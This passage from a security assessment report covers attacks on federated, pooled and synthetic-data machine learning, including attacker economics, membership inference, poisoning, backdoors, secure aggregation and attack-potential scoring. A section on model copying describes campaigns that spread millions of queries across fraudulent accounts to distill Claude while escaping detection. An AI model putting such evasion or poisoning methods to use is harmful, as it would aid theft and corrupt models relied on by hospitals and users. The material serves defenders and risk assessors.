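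| Users | Profit from the backdoor | Profit from text messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 million | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 million | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 10 million | $340,000 | $290,000 |

With 1.5 to 5 million users, the backdoor would make money, but a criminal would still do better by sending text messages. Above 5 million users, the backdoor is the better choice because its development cost is spread over more people.

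Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. If a compromised phone costs $2, text messages are more profitable at every size. If AI tools reduce the development cost to $10,000 and the cost of text messages stays the same, the backdoor breaks even at 250,000 users and is always the better choice. An assessor who records one figure for attacker value should therefore also record how much it can change before the rating changes.

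A modest defence can make the attack unprofitable without making it impossible. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, limiting the length of updates raised the share of clients that an attacker needed from about 1% to 10%. At 10%, the phones in this example would cost ten cents per user and the expected income would be five cents, so the criminal would lose money however many users there were.

### Five attackers and their aims

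A competitor inside a federation mostly wants data. A drug company, for example, could use membership inference or gradient inversion to learn which compounds its rivals are testing, without harming the shared model that it also uses. It could also learn this by hiring a rival's chemist. Poisoning suits a competitor less well, because it would receive the same damaged model as everyone else unless it kept a clean copy or planted a backdoor that affects only inputs its rivals care about.

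A server operator who wants data already has the updates, unless the federation uses secure aggregation. The main deterrent is the risk of discovery. If the hospitals' contractor would lose a $5 million business if caught, and the chance of being caught is 1%, its expected loss is $50,000. With 1,000 patients in the federation, each record would have to bring in more than $50 for the theft to pay. But a dishonest employee risks only a job, and a contractor close to bankruptcy has little to lose. The assessor should therefore consider everyone who has access to the updates, as well as the company that signed the contract.

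An outside attacker with compromised phones could use them to control the model's outputs, as in the keyboard example, or to disrupt the service and demand money to stop. But the phones also contain passwords and banking apps, so the attacker can rob their owners directly. The attacker could do both with the same phones, but unusual model updates might lead the operator to the compromised devices and end the robberies too.

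A free-rider wants the model without contributing to it. The easiest method is to send back the shared model unchanged and claim to have trained it. In the three-hospital example, the shared value starts at 2.0. If the largest hospital returns 2.0 without training, the new value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.9. The other two hospitals would have reached 1.75 on their own, so the free-rider cuts their progress from 0.25 to 0.1. It gains only by avoiding the work of preparing its data, but the attack takes almost no effort, and the free-rider may not think of itself as an attacker. Among institutions that trust one another, the free-rider may well be the most likely of the five types of attacker.

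A state may want data about particular people, control over a model's outputs, the model itself, or disruption. It doesn't need to make a profit, and it can store model updates for decades until someone finds a way to read them. A language model trained across three US nuclear security laboratories could be worth a great deal of effort to attack. But a state also has more alternatives than any other attacker, since it can use its own hackers or order a company on its territory to hand over data.

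In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The report sorts the cases into seven areas of harm. In six of them, including hacking and fraud, people used the model as a tool, and in the seventh they tried to copy it. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so these proportions are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

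### What attackers have been seen to do

Much research on attacking machine learning concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers often use the model's gradients to find the smallest effective change. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from three case studies and other evidence that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks.

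Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had computed gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades and that can still get past a modern detector.

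Real services also rarely consist of a model alone. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. An attacker has to get past every layer, not only the deep-learning model. However, Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title. Their presentation ends with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients.

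This evidence comes from phishing and spam, and it does not transfer easily to federated learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, and explains that they cannot see the gradients of a deployed model. In a federation, every participating client downloads the model and can compute its gradients, which removes that obstacle.

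Reports of "real-world" attacks also need checking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. The problems it checks for include attacks that would not have given a real attacker what they wanted, and attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against production systems. Such cases show that an attack is feasible, but not whether anyone would profit from it.

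### Surveys and incident records

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. They found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice, but ordinary threats such as botnets and weak access control seemed to worry respondents more. When respondents considered an attack irrelevant, it was often because their application or its deployment made the attack infeasible, so they were already filtering attacks by applicability.

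The 2023 survey asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. Of these, 6.6% reported that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% reported that outsiders could also submit inputs to the finished model, which is necessary to trigger a backdoor. More than a third let outsiders query the finished model and see its outputs, which is enough to attempt membership inference or to copy the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more.

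The 6.6% figure is not very reassuring for a federation, which lets every client supply training data by design. Attackers also do not always need access to the data. Almost half of the respondents fine-tune models from third parties, and an attacker could poison such a model before they receive it. The answers also cover only the routes that practitioners know about, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America.

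Documentation of actual incidents is limited. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practices. The researchers could not thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives because published accounts omit too much about the company and its application.

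There is even less evidence for federated systems. Shejwalkar, Chen, Shi and their colleagues attacked simulations or their own installations, which shows what is possible but not how often real adversaries attack working federations. An operator who looks for real attacks and finds none should note which databases they searched and when, so that the next assessor can tell whether they searched carefully or assumed there were none.

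### Copying models through their public interfaces

Attacks on generative models are much better documented, particularly attempts to copy them. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

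| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

The companies gained access through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so most could avoid standing out. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by overall patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability.

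Larger cases followed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports a letter to the US Senate in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of using the accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say that copying considerably shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

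Anthropic has its own interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the companies and uses the cases to argue for restrictions on chip exports. There is also disagreement about what counts as theft. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. The US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

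Even with these reservations, the campaigns are consistent with attackers choosing the cheapest route. The copiers only had to ask a very large number of ordinary questions, without needing gradients or a break-in. At an illustrative ten cents each, the 28.8 million exchanges would have cost about $2.9 million, which is little for a large company trying to catch up with its strongest competitors.

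Defenders can make copying less worthwhile. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. If the copiers spend as much as before, each useful exchange now costs them 10 to 100 times more, and the same 28.8 million exchanges would cost between $29 million and $288 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which makes the data less valuable. But some copiers may have switched to another source. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations from third parties as harder to stop than direct copying.

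Model copying matters to a federation only if outsiders can query the finished model. Members already have the model's parameters, so they have no reason to copy it through an interface. If the three hospitals opened their model to the public, they would have to add copying to their list of applicable attacks. Limits on accounts and queries would make copying harder, and would also make it harder to extract memorized patient records.

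### Do generative systems attract more attackers?

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, argue that generative systems are a more lucrative target than earlier machine learning systems. Generative systems are expensive to run, so companies first use them where they can earn or save the most, such as healthcare, customer service and software engineering. The earliest versions are also the least secure, so insecure systems end up where a successful attack does the most damage. The researchers expect this to attract many more malicious actors.

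The distillation campaigns support part of this argument. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and programming, the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models. These are also among its most commercially valuable abilities.

However, a hospital may lose a great deal if its model stops working, while the attacker gains nothing unless they can demand a ransom. The argument also depends on high running costs. If these fall, companies will use generative models for trivial tasks too, and an assessor can no longer assume that a system is valuable just because it is generative.

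The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues offers some evidence against the argument. They found no relationship between an organisation's exposure to attacks and its size, its field or how long it had used machine learning. With 139 respondents, they would probably have detected a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The survey also predates most commercial use of large language models. An assessor should therefore consider what an attacker would gain from a particular system instead of raising the rating for every generative model.

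### Changing motives and missing reports

Any estimate of what an attacker stands to gain is partly a guess about the attacker's motives, which can change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A federation can become an attractive target just as suddenly if it adds genomes to its data or a well-known politician becomes a patient at one of its hospitals.

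The lack of reported attacks is also hard to interpret. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write that attackers increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI systems, while sharing reports of such incidents is still an emerging practice. The survey of 271 practitioners included questions on whether they would notice an attack, but Grosse and colleagues could not use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale.

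How much a lack of reports reveals depends on how many attacks become public. If each attack independently has a chance $d$ of becoming public, the probability that $k$ attacks produce no report at all is

$$(1-d)^k$$

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Probability of no report after 10 attacks | Attacks needed before silence has a probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
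| 0.5% | 95% | 598 |

Large-scale copying leaves millions of requests in the provider's records, so the chance of discovery is fairly high. Poisoning that ruins a model is also hard to miss, though a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy may escape notice. By contrast, a server operator who attempts gradient inversion already receives the updates and can analyse a copy in private, so the clients see nothing unusual. For that attack, $d$ may be close to zero, and a complete lack of reports is then almost no evidence that nobody does it.

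An attacker's low expected gain justifies a lower rating for the keyboard backdoor while the app has two million users, because attackers can make more money from text messages and the operator can watch the number of users grow. It is a weak reason to lower the rating for gradient inversion by the hospitals' contractor, because nobody would notice the attack and the contractor's motives could change as soon as someone else buys the company.

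## How the assessment differs from that of centralized learning

If the hospitals pooled their records instead of sending updates, the contractor would have no updates to invert, but whoever ran the pool could read every record. The hospitals therefore have to compare a federation with the designs they would otherwise use before deciding whether it is too risky.

### Three designs for one model

Suppose the three hospitals, with 100, 300 and 600 patient records, want a model that predicts who will develop heart failure. They have three main options:

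- With pooled data, the two smaller hospitals copy their records to the largest one, which trains the model and lets the others query it.
- In a federation, each hospital trains on its own records and sends updates to the contractor's server.
- With synthetic data, each hospital trains a generative model on its own records and gives synthetic records to the other two. Each then trains a risk model on its own real records and the synthetic ones it has received.

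The applicability filter removes gradient inversion from the pooled and synthetic designs, because hospitals don't send updates in either one. Poisoning applies to all three designs, but the victims can check for it in different ways. The operator of a pool can look for impossible values and compare a sample of records with the patients' charts. A federation's server never receives the records, so it can do neither. Synthetic records can be read, but there are no charts to compare them with.

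The most feasible attack on a pool is ordinary theft. Suppose someone has a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one system and copying everything on it. The hospitals need their own records for treatment in every design, so pooling only adds copies. With a pool, thieves have three systems to try, and the chance of at least one break-in is $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$. A federation adds the contractor's server as a fourth system, which raises the chance to 7.8%, but its worst single break-in exposes 600 records instead of 1,000. The expected loss is about 28 records a year with the pool and 20 with the federation, plus whatever a thief can work out from the federation's updates.

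The designs also differ in what the hospitals can undo. The operator of a pool can delete the records after training, but a federation cannot recall its updates or old models. Once a hospital releases synthetic records, it cannot withdraw them or fix flaws in them, although it can improve the next release.

Growth makes a centralized data pool a more valuable target, but it has mixed effects on the risk to a federation. With synthetic data, more recipients mean more copies, but training each generative model on more patients usually reduces the trace each patient leaves in it.

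| Criterion | Pooled data | Federation | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Theft of all records, poisoned records, attacks on the finished model | Attacks on the finished model, poisoned updates, gradient inversion, membership inference during training | Membership inference and extraction from the released records, poisoned synthetic records |
| Current feasibility | High for theft, which needs no machine learning | High for membership inference by some servers; mixed for gradient inversion | Low to moderate for membership inference |
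| Future feasibility | Changes little, since a thief can already read the records | Better methods threaten stored updates and old models | Better methods threaten every released copy |
| Lifetime | The operator can delete the pool, but not stolen copies | Each party can delete only its own copies | Released data stay available indefinitely |
| Growth | The target becomes richer | More insiders, each with less influence | More copies; less trace of each patient if the generator trains on more of them |
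| Attacker value | Complete records | Membership, parts of records, or influence over the model | Mostly evidence that a person was a patient |

### Membership inference against both kinds of training

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, ran membership inference attacks against centralized models and federations of four clients. Their attack exploits the way training pushes the gradient for each training record towards zero. If the gradient for a candidate record is unusually small, the record was probably in the training data.

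Researchers have also tested an attack in which the server interferes with training. The server stops sending one client the others' contributions, so that the client's model retains more about its own data. To find out whether the client has a particular record, the server then alters the model to perform worse on that record. The client's next round of training sharply corrects the error if its data includes the record, and otherwise the error remains.

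The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%. "Holds the model" means the attacker has the finished model's parameters.

| Data | Centralized: can only query | Centralized: holds the model | Federation: another client | Federation: server that only watches | Federation: server that interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% | 62.4% | 66.4% | 71.7% |
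| Shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Photographs (AlexNet model) | 74.2% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| Photographs (DenseNet model) | 67.7% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 79.2% | 87.3% |

A server that only observed training was slightly less successful at attacking models trained on hospital and shopping records than someone with access to a centralized model. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which reduces each client's influence on the shared model. The server did much better than the centralized attacker on photographs. That comparison is less fair because the centralized models came from public collections and had trained on 50,000 pictures, while each client had 30,000, some of them shared with other clients.

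The server's main advantage is that it sees the model repeatedly, whereas an outsider who attacks a centralized model normally sees only the finished version. Limited computing power restricted the researchers to five observations of each client. The server was right 57.4% of the time when the observations came from the first 25 passes through the photographs, and 85.1% of the time when they were spread over passes 100 to 300. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a federated language model, where attacks did little better than guessing at first, improved as training continued and then levelled off. According to *United We Defend* (2026), attacks that track the model's error on a record or similar statistics over many rounds outperform those based on updates alone.

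### What a server can learn about small hospitals

The server did even better in more recent tests on medical data. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a federation of four treatment centres that trained a model to turn magnetic resonance images into synthetic CT scans. The centres had only 79 patients between them. The server calculated the gradient that each candidate pair of images would produce and measured how closely each centre's update matched its direction. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the server almost always ranked a patient in the training data above one who was not.

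Gradient inversion did much worse in the same federation. Even when each update came from a single image slice, the attack recovered only the rough shape of the anatomy. An assessor of this system should therefore rate membership inference by the server as a much greater risk than gradient inversion, at least for now.

Secure aggregation reduced the attack's AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues describe these values as near random, but an attacker could reverse the answers of an attack with an AUC of 0.23 and get an AUC of 0.77. The 0.23 came from a centre with only 15 patients, so it may be due to chance. The researchers also reused an attack that requires individual updates. Its failure shows that secure aggregation hid those updates, but not that the combined update is safe from other attacks.

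Splitting the data may itself increase leakage. *FPLIER* (2026) compared two attacks on a model of gene activity, one using the statistics exposed during federated training and the other using the released model. When there were fewer samples than measured features, the attack on the training statistics had an AUC close to 1. The attack on the released model was weaker but still far better than guessing. The attack on the training statistics became much less effective as the number of samples approached the number of features. If the same holds for the messages each hospital sends, a study with 500 measurements per patient would be fairly safe if all 1,000 patients were pooled, but the 100 patients at its smallest hospital would be exposed.

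NIST organised a test on this kind of data in 2025, using soybean and dog genes in place of human ones. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack on the soybean federation by a server that colludes with one of the four clients. The attacker knows which records that client used and uses them to learn how a model behaves on its training data. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or answer "none", so guessing would be right only about 26% of the time.

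| Noise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Epsilon of 200 | 38.4% |
| Epsilon of 10 | 24.7% |

These results suggest that noise helps, but NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that the most successful membership attacks did about equally well at all three settings. The best attack on the most vulnerable client was right 80% of the time. The two accounts probably summarize different attacks and clients. With 73 records, the drop from 39 correct answers to 28 could also be partly due to chance. The organisers trained each model for 100 passes over very little data, which de Carvalho Bertoli points out favours the attacker. At an epsilon of 10, the model learned very little in a more realistic simulation, so the hospitals could not simply choose that setting.

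As with the hospital images, reconstruction was harder than membership inference. Attackers recovered less than 10% of the genes that identify individuals in the soybean data and up to 40% in the dog data. One entrant built a highly successful attack with the help of the default version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A curious hospital employee may therefore need less expertise than the Swedish providers assumed in 2022, though the organisers also gave entrants suitable comparison data.

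### When the federation trains a generative model

Hospitals could also combine the federated and synthetic designs by training one generative model together and releasing its synthetic records. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro concluded in 2024 that privacy and protection against tampering remained unsolved for federated models of tabular data. *The Geometry of Privacy* (Arroyo Galende, Apellániz et al., 2026) divides the membership risk in such a federation into two stages: whether one client's contribution remains detectable after averaging, and then whether it reveals anything about that client's records.

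For the first stage, let $u$ be the client's weighted update and $B$ the sum of all the others. The strength of the client's signal is

$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert u + B \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2 + 2r\lambda}}$$

where $r$ is the length of $B$ divided by the length of $u$. The number $\lambda$ is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

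If five clients send identical updates, $r$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the signal is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. If their updates are equally long but unrelated, $r$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0, so the signal is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. In general, the signal of one client among $K$ is $1/K$ for identical updates and $1/\sqrt{K}$ for unrelated ones. The researchers count a signal as detectable above 0.1, so hiding one client's update takes more than 10 clients if the updates are identical, or more than 100 if they are unrelated. A round of 1,000 phones would usually be large enough to hide an update, but a group of hospitals would not.

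The ratio is misleading when updates cancel out. If the other clients' updates exactly cancel the target's, the sum is zero and the ratio is infinite, although the server receives no information. The analysis must therefore also account for the noise in what the server receives.

In the second stage, Arroyo Galende and colleagues compare the model with and without the client's update. If the update makes the model fit that client's own records better, they treat the change as a possible clue to membership.

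In a simulation, five clients trained a generative model on images of tissue for 20 rounds. The estimated risk fell from 1 to 0 by the middle of training when the images were distributed at random, but stayed at 1 throughout when the clients held different types of tissue. All the signals passed the first stage, so the difference came from the second. Three general hospitals with similar patients might therefore reveal less about one another than a children's hospital, a heart clinic and a cancer centre would.

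A risk of 1 means that both conditions held in every simulated case, with even a tiny improvement in fit counting. It does not mean that an attacker could identify every patient. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can separate the client's update from the others, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The score is therefore a worst-case warning, and the hospitals would still have to test an actual attack.

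### How much synthetic records reveal

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements for synthetic data from a competition in which 71 participants attacked diffusion models, each trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. The organisers measured the share of true members an attack identified when it wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, so guessing would identify 10%.

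| Data | Attacker has only synthetic records | Attacker also has the generator |
|---|---|---|
| One table | 25% | 46% |
| Several linked tables | 23% | 35% |

A hospital should therefore release only the synthetic records and keep the generator. Even the weaker attack, which uses only those records, can do harm if the attacker already suspects someone. On the earlier list of 100,000 people, 600 of them patients, an attack that flags 25% of patients and 10% of everyone else names 150 patients and 9,940 other people, so only 1.5% of the names are right. But if an employer already thinks a job applicant has a 50% chance of having been a patient, a positive result raises that to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) ≈ 71%. With the generator, it would rise to 82%.

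Tests on hospital data have been more reassuring. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, audited four generators of intensive-care records. They found that established attacks, including one that used data from other hospitals, were ineffective when the training dataset was large enough. Their training data contained about 21,000 intensive-care stays, roughly the number of transactions per generator in MIDST, so dataset size alone cannot explain the different results. The MIDST competitors also had 30 practice models whose training records they knew, and three months to develop attacks for those generators. Nobody has yet made a comparable effort to attack intensive-care generators.

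The type of generator and data also matters. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared three generators on two medical datasets. Membership inference was no better than guessing for any of them on MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, but the results differed on AI-READI, a smaller diabetes dataset. Usefulness here is the AUC of a classifier trained on the synthetic records and tested on real ones.

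| Generator | AUC of membership inference | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| EMR-WGAN | 0.501 | 0.747 |
| RLSyn | 0.544 | 0.873 |
| EHRDiff | 0.601 | 0.871 |

The safest generator produced the least useful data. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) explains that a generator that reproduces the population more precisely can also preserve traces of individuals. But RLSyn's data was as useful as EHRDiff's and leaked less, so a hospital can sometimes reduce the risk by choosing a better generator. The hospital with 100 patients has far less data than most of these tests used, so it should not rely on their reassuring results.

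A hospital may also struggle to test its own synthetic data. The strongest attacks require training hundreds of copies of the generator, half with the target record and half without, to learn what difference the record makes. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) cites an evaluation that used 75,000 records to test datasets of 1,000. A common, less demanding test measures whether synthetic records are closer to the training records than to other real ones, but it can miss leaks that membership inference finds.

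Scassola and colleagues propose a test that trains the generator only twice. The hospital with 600 patients could carry it out like this:

1. Set aside two groups of 120 patients, and use the remaining 360 in both training sets.
2. Train one generator on the first group plus the shared patients, and another on the second group plus the shared patients.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart.
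4. Check whether the classifier can also tell which of the two groups each of the 240 real patients belongs to.

If it can, the synthetic data contain information about individual patients. The researchers report that the scores correlate with those of attacks that require much more computation. They work for Aindo, which has its own synthetic data generator, so an independent comparison would be useful. A good score also indicates resistance only to attacks known at the time.

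### Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates

In centralized learning, the operator can both protect the records from outsiders and inspect them for manipulation. A federation has to choose how much the server can access, which creates a conflict between privacy and protection against poisoning.

Raggio and colleagues tested both sides of the conflict on their medical images. To simulate poisoning, they replaced part of one centre's training images with noise. The server then combined the centres' models by taking either the average or the median of each parameter. The table shows the error at an outside hospital, in Hounsfield units (the standard scale for CT scans), when the largest centre was dishonest.

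| Noise in the largest centre's images | Error with averaging | Error with median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 |
| 10% | 121 | 109 |
| 50% | 207 | 114 |
| 100% | 787 | 131 |

The median prevented most of the damage from heavy noise. With 10% noise, it did not consistently outperform averaging across the other centres, perhaps because slight noise resembles ordinary differences between scanners. If the images were pooled, anyone who opened one made entirely of noise would notice it at once.

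The researchers call secure aggregation and the median complementary, but tested them separately. An ordinary secure aggregation server cannot calculate a median, because it receives only a sum. In the earlier example, the dishonest hospital reported 26 to move the shared value to 5.0. Without secure aggregation, the server receives weighted contributions of 2.6, 0.6 and 1.8, and can divide each by the hospital's weight to recover the reported values of 26, 2 and 3. With secure aggregation, it receives only 5.0, so it may detect the jump but cannot identify which hospital caused it.

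Larger federations can give up some privacy to limit the influence of a dishonest member. Suppose 12 equally weighted hospitals form four groups of three, and secure aggregation reveals only each group's average to the server. If the honest groups report 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, and the group with a dishonest member reports 5.0, the average of the four values is about 3.1, but the median is 2.55. The server can also trace the unusual value to a group of three hospitals. However, each hospital's update is now combined with only two others instead of eleven, and two members of a group can work together to calculate the third's update. A federation of three hospitals is too small for this arrangement.

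A federation that uses secure aggregation could run a poisoning-resistant rule on the protected updates, as *PRoVeFL* does, if it can find independent parties to operate the servers. Each hospital could also test every new model on its own patients' data before accepting it. This would expose a large loss of accuracy without revealing any updates, but would probably miss a backdoor. An assessor should reassess the risk of poisoning after a federation adopts secure aggregation, because the defence on which the earlier rating was based may no longer work.

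### Who carries out the assessment

In centralized learning, the operator of the data pool can assess the whole system on its own. It can inspect the data, read the access logs, and change a defence as soon as a test fails. In a federation, no member can inspect the others' records or computers, and a change usually needs everyone's agreement.

Members may also disagree for good reasons. The hospital with 100 patients may be the most exposed to membership inference, while the one with 600 has the most patients to protect and contributes most to the model. If they add noise, the smallest hospital gains protection it needs, but the largest may get a worse model than it could train on its own data. A shared rating is meaningful only if the members first agree on which attackers to consider and how much accuracy they will give up.

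Organisations find this difficult even for their own projects. NIST reports that they struggle with every step of introducing privacy-enhancing technology, lack a common language for it, and have very few case studies. Most have poorly defined goals for their data, and each believes its problems are unique. Hospitals that have not settled these questions internally will have trouble agreeing on them with other hospitals.

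Each member also depends on the others' security. If ten hospitals each have a 2% chance per year of a serious break-in, the chance of at least one is 18%. If one of them has a 20% chance instead, the chance of at least one rises to 33%. An intruder gets the breached hospital's records and the shared model, and can send poisoned updates in the hospital's name. A questionnaire about security is weak evidence that a member is safe, so the members need the right to audit one another or appoint an auditor they all trust.

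The agreement should also cover what happens when a member leaves. A departing hospital has copies of the shared models and can attack them for years. It may later be broken into, or merge with a company that the others would not have admitted. The members can require it to delete the models and report later break-ins, but they cannot verify that every copy is gone. If it wants its patients' influence removed, the others may have to train a new model without its data, and they should decide in advance who would pay for that. The operator of a central data pool would also have to retrain, but could do so without coordinating with anyone.

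A hospital that releases synthetic records can assess the risk alone. But it has to get the assessment right before the release, and it may never hear about attacks on copies of the records.

### Safer or riskier for whom?

Whether a federation is safer than a pool depends on the attacker. In the three-hospital example, where the largest hospital runs the pool, the comparison is as follows:

| Attacker | With pooled data | With a federation | Safer design |
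|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief who wants many records | Can steal all 1,000 at once | Has to break into each hospital or attack updates | Federation |
| Curious employee at the largest hospital | Can read the other hospitals' records | Has to infer them from the shared model | Federation |
| Curious employee at a smaller hospital | Can only query the model | Has the parameters of many versions | Pooled data |
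| The contractor | Receives nothing | Receives updates | Pooled data |
| Dishonest hospital that wants to corrupt the model | Has to submit records that the operator can inspect | Can submit any update | Pooled data |
| Outsider who queries the finished model | Can attempt membership inference | Can attempt the same attack | Neither, in general |

Federated and centralized learning differ more on some risks than on others. On the Texas hospital records, an attacker who could only query a centralized model correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 63.0% of the time. Another client in the federation was right 62.4% of the time by observing training and 66.4% by interfering with it, so being in the federation gave a curious hospital only a small advantage. In centralized learning, an employee with access to the pooled records can simply read them.

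The pool's advantage against poisoning also depends on whether its operator inspects the records it receives. If nobody checks them, a dishonest hospital can insert mislabelled records there too, although it still cannot multiply their effect as it could with an update.

The result for the contractor would reverse if the hospitals hired it to run the pool. The contractor would then be able to read all 1,000 records, and a federation would be much safer, even without secure aggregation.

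## Turning the criteria into a rating

The hospitals need to rate the attacks each design is open to so that they can decide which to defend against first. Security evaluators already have methods for rating attacks on smartcards and cars, mostly by adding up the effort an attack takes, and a newer method called FRAME rates attacks on machine learning. These methods work well for assessing what an attacker can do now, but they take little account of how long the data stay sensitive.

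### Points for an attacker's effort

The attack-potential method comes from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022*, a manual for evaluating the security of IT products under an international standard. The evaluator describes one way of attacking a product, scores it on five kinds of effort and adds up the scores.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 |
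| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

An attacker with "basic" potential can succeed at an attack that totals up to 9 points. An attack with 10 to 13 points requires "enhanced-basic" potential, one with 14 to 19 requires "moderate" potential, and one with 20 to 24 requires "high" potential. An attack with 25 points or more is beyond an attacker with "high" potential.

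The manual works through an example in which an attacker guesses a user's code. The weakest codes have four different digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 combinations. The system forbids 14 of these because they are sequences such as 3456, so 5,026 remain, and the attacker tries half of them on average. At one attempt a minute, that takes about 42 hours. A layman can do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. The total should be 2 according to the manual's own table, because the example also assumes "easy" access. The difference does not matter for such a simple attack, but one point can change the rating of an attack near a boundary.

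The five factors are partly interchangeable. An expert may need less time than a layman, and someone who publishes a good attack program lowers the expertise that everyone else needs. Common Criteria tells evaluators to use the combination with the lowest point total. It also warns that the point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. It adds that several weaknesses that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

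The method includes a simple version of the lifetime criterion. If a product changes its secret key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the evaluator rates the attacker's access as "none", and the attack counts as impossible in that environment. The same rule would exclude an attack that takes three years against shopping records that stop being sensitive after two. But the rule can only exclude attacks, so data that stay sensitive for 80 years get no extra weight, even though attackers have 80 years to improve their methods.

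Attacker value has no points either. The manual says that, except in extreme cases, it is difficult to estimate the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation, and that a target's value is hard to relate to motivation because it is subjective. It leaves motivation to the people who decide how strong an attacker the product must resist.

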